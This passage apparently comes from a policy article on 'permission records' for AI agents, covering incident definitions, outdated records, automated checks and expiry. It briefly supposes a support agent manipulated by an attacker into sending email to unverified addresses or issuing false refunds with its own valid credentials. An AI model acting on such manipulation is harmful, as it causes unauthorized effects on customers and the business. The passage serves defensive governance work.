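General laws apply even if they don't mention agents. If the shop has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to protect their personal data with appropriate security measures. The shop would generally have to report a leak of customer records to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. The regulation doesn't explicitly require a permission record, but one could help the shop show what precautions it had taken and how many customers a leak might affect.

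According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. They were referring to the definitions in FISMA, the American law on federal information security, and in NIST's guide to incident response. A manipulated support agent uses its own valid credentials, so there may be no break-in to report. OpenAI suggests that an incident should include any failure or misuse that causes an unauthorized effect, or plausibly could. This definition works only if somebody has written down which effects are authorized. With that record, an email to an unverified address is clearly an incident. A false $50 refund is harder to classify because it is within the agent's limits, so staff would have to compare it with the agent's purpose.

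### When the record is out of date

The most serious practical objection to permission records is that they go out of date. Suppose an administrator raises the refund cap to $5,000 for a holiday sale and forgets to lower it, while the record still lists $1,000. An outdated record may be worse than none, because staff who respond to an attack will rely on the wrong figure and may decide the problem can wait until morning.

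Dykstra includes maintenance over time among six conditions for responsibly relying on a system that nobody fully understands. The others are a limited scope with explicit assumptions, evidence that people can inspect, assigned responsibility, visible unknowns, and enough information to act on. He also proposes measuring "invalidation latency" to test whether such arrangements hold up as systems change. For the shop, this could be the time between the change to the cap and someone marking the record as wrong.

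Software can keep that time short for much of the record. A nightly job could compare the record with the caps in the payment service, the list of tools on each server and the permissions of the agent's account, and alert the owner to any difference. The wrong cap would then go unnoticed for at most a day. The shop could also generate the settings from the record, so that administrators have to edit the record to change a cap.

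Expiry covers some of the remaining cases. If nobody renews the record within 90 days, the authorization server stops issuing tokens to the agent, and people notice the outage. But expired credentials already cause many outages, so the server should warn the owner two weeks ahead, and the ticket system should send tickets to staff if the agent stops.

Software can't check whether $50 is still a sensible threshold, whether the supervisor reads what she approves, or whether the head of support still works there, so a person has to. The quarterly drill is a good time to do it. If the drill shows that staff need five hours to revoke access, the entry for retained authority should change from 60 records to 100.

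Some agents change too quickly, or can do too much, for a detailed record. For example, nobody can list every operation available to a coding agent with a shell. Its entry for retained authority might state that an attacker could do anything the credentials on the developer's laptop allow. This is imprecise, but it shows the owner that they need to limit those credentials before limiting the agent itself.

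Writing records also takes time, especially in a company with hundreds of agents. OpenAI advises companies to set priorities by potential impact, and they can decide how long each record should be in the same way. An agent that can only read a public page of opening hours and answer questions about it might need a three-line record: its owner, its purpose, and a rule that any new tool requires a full record.
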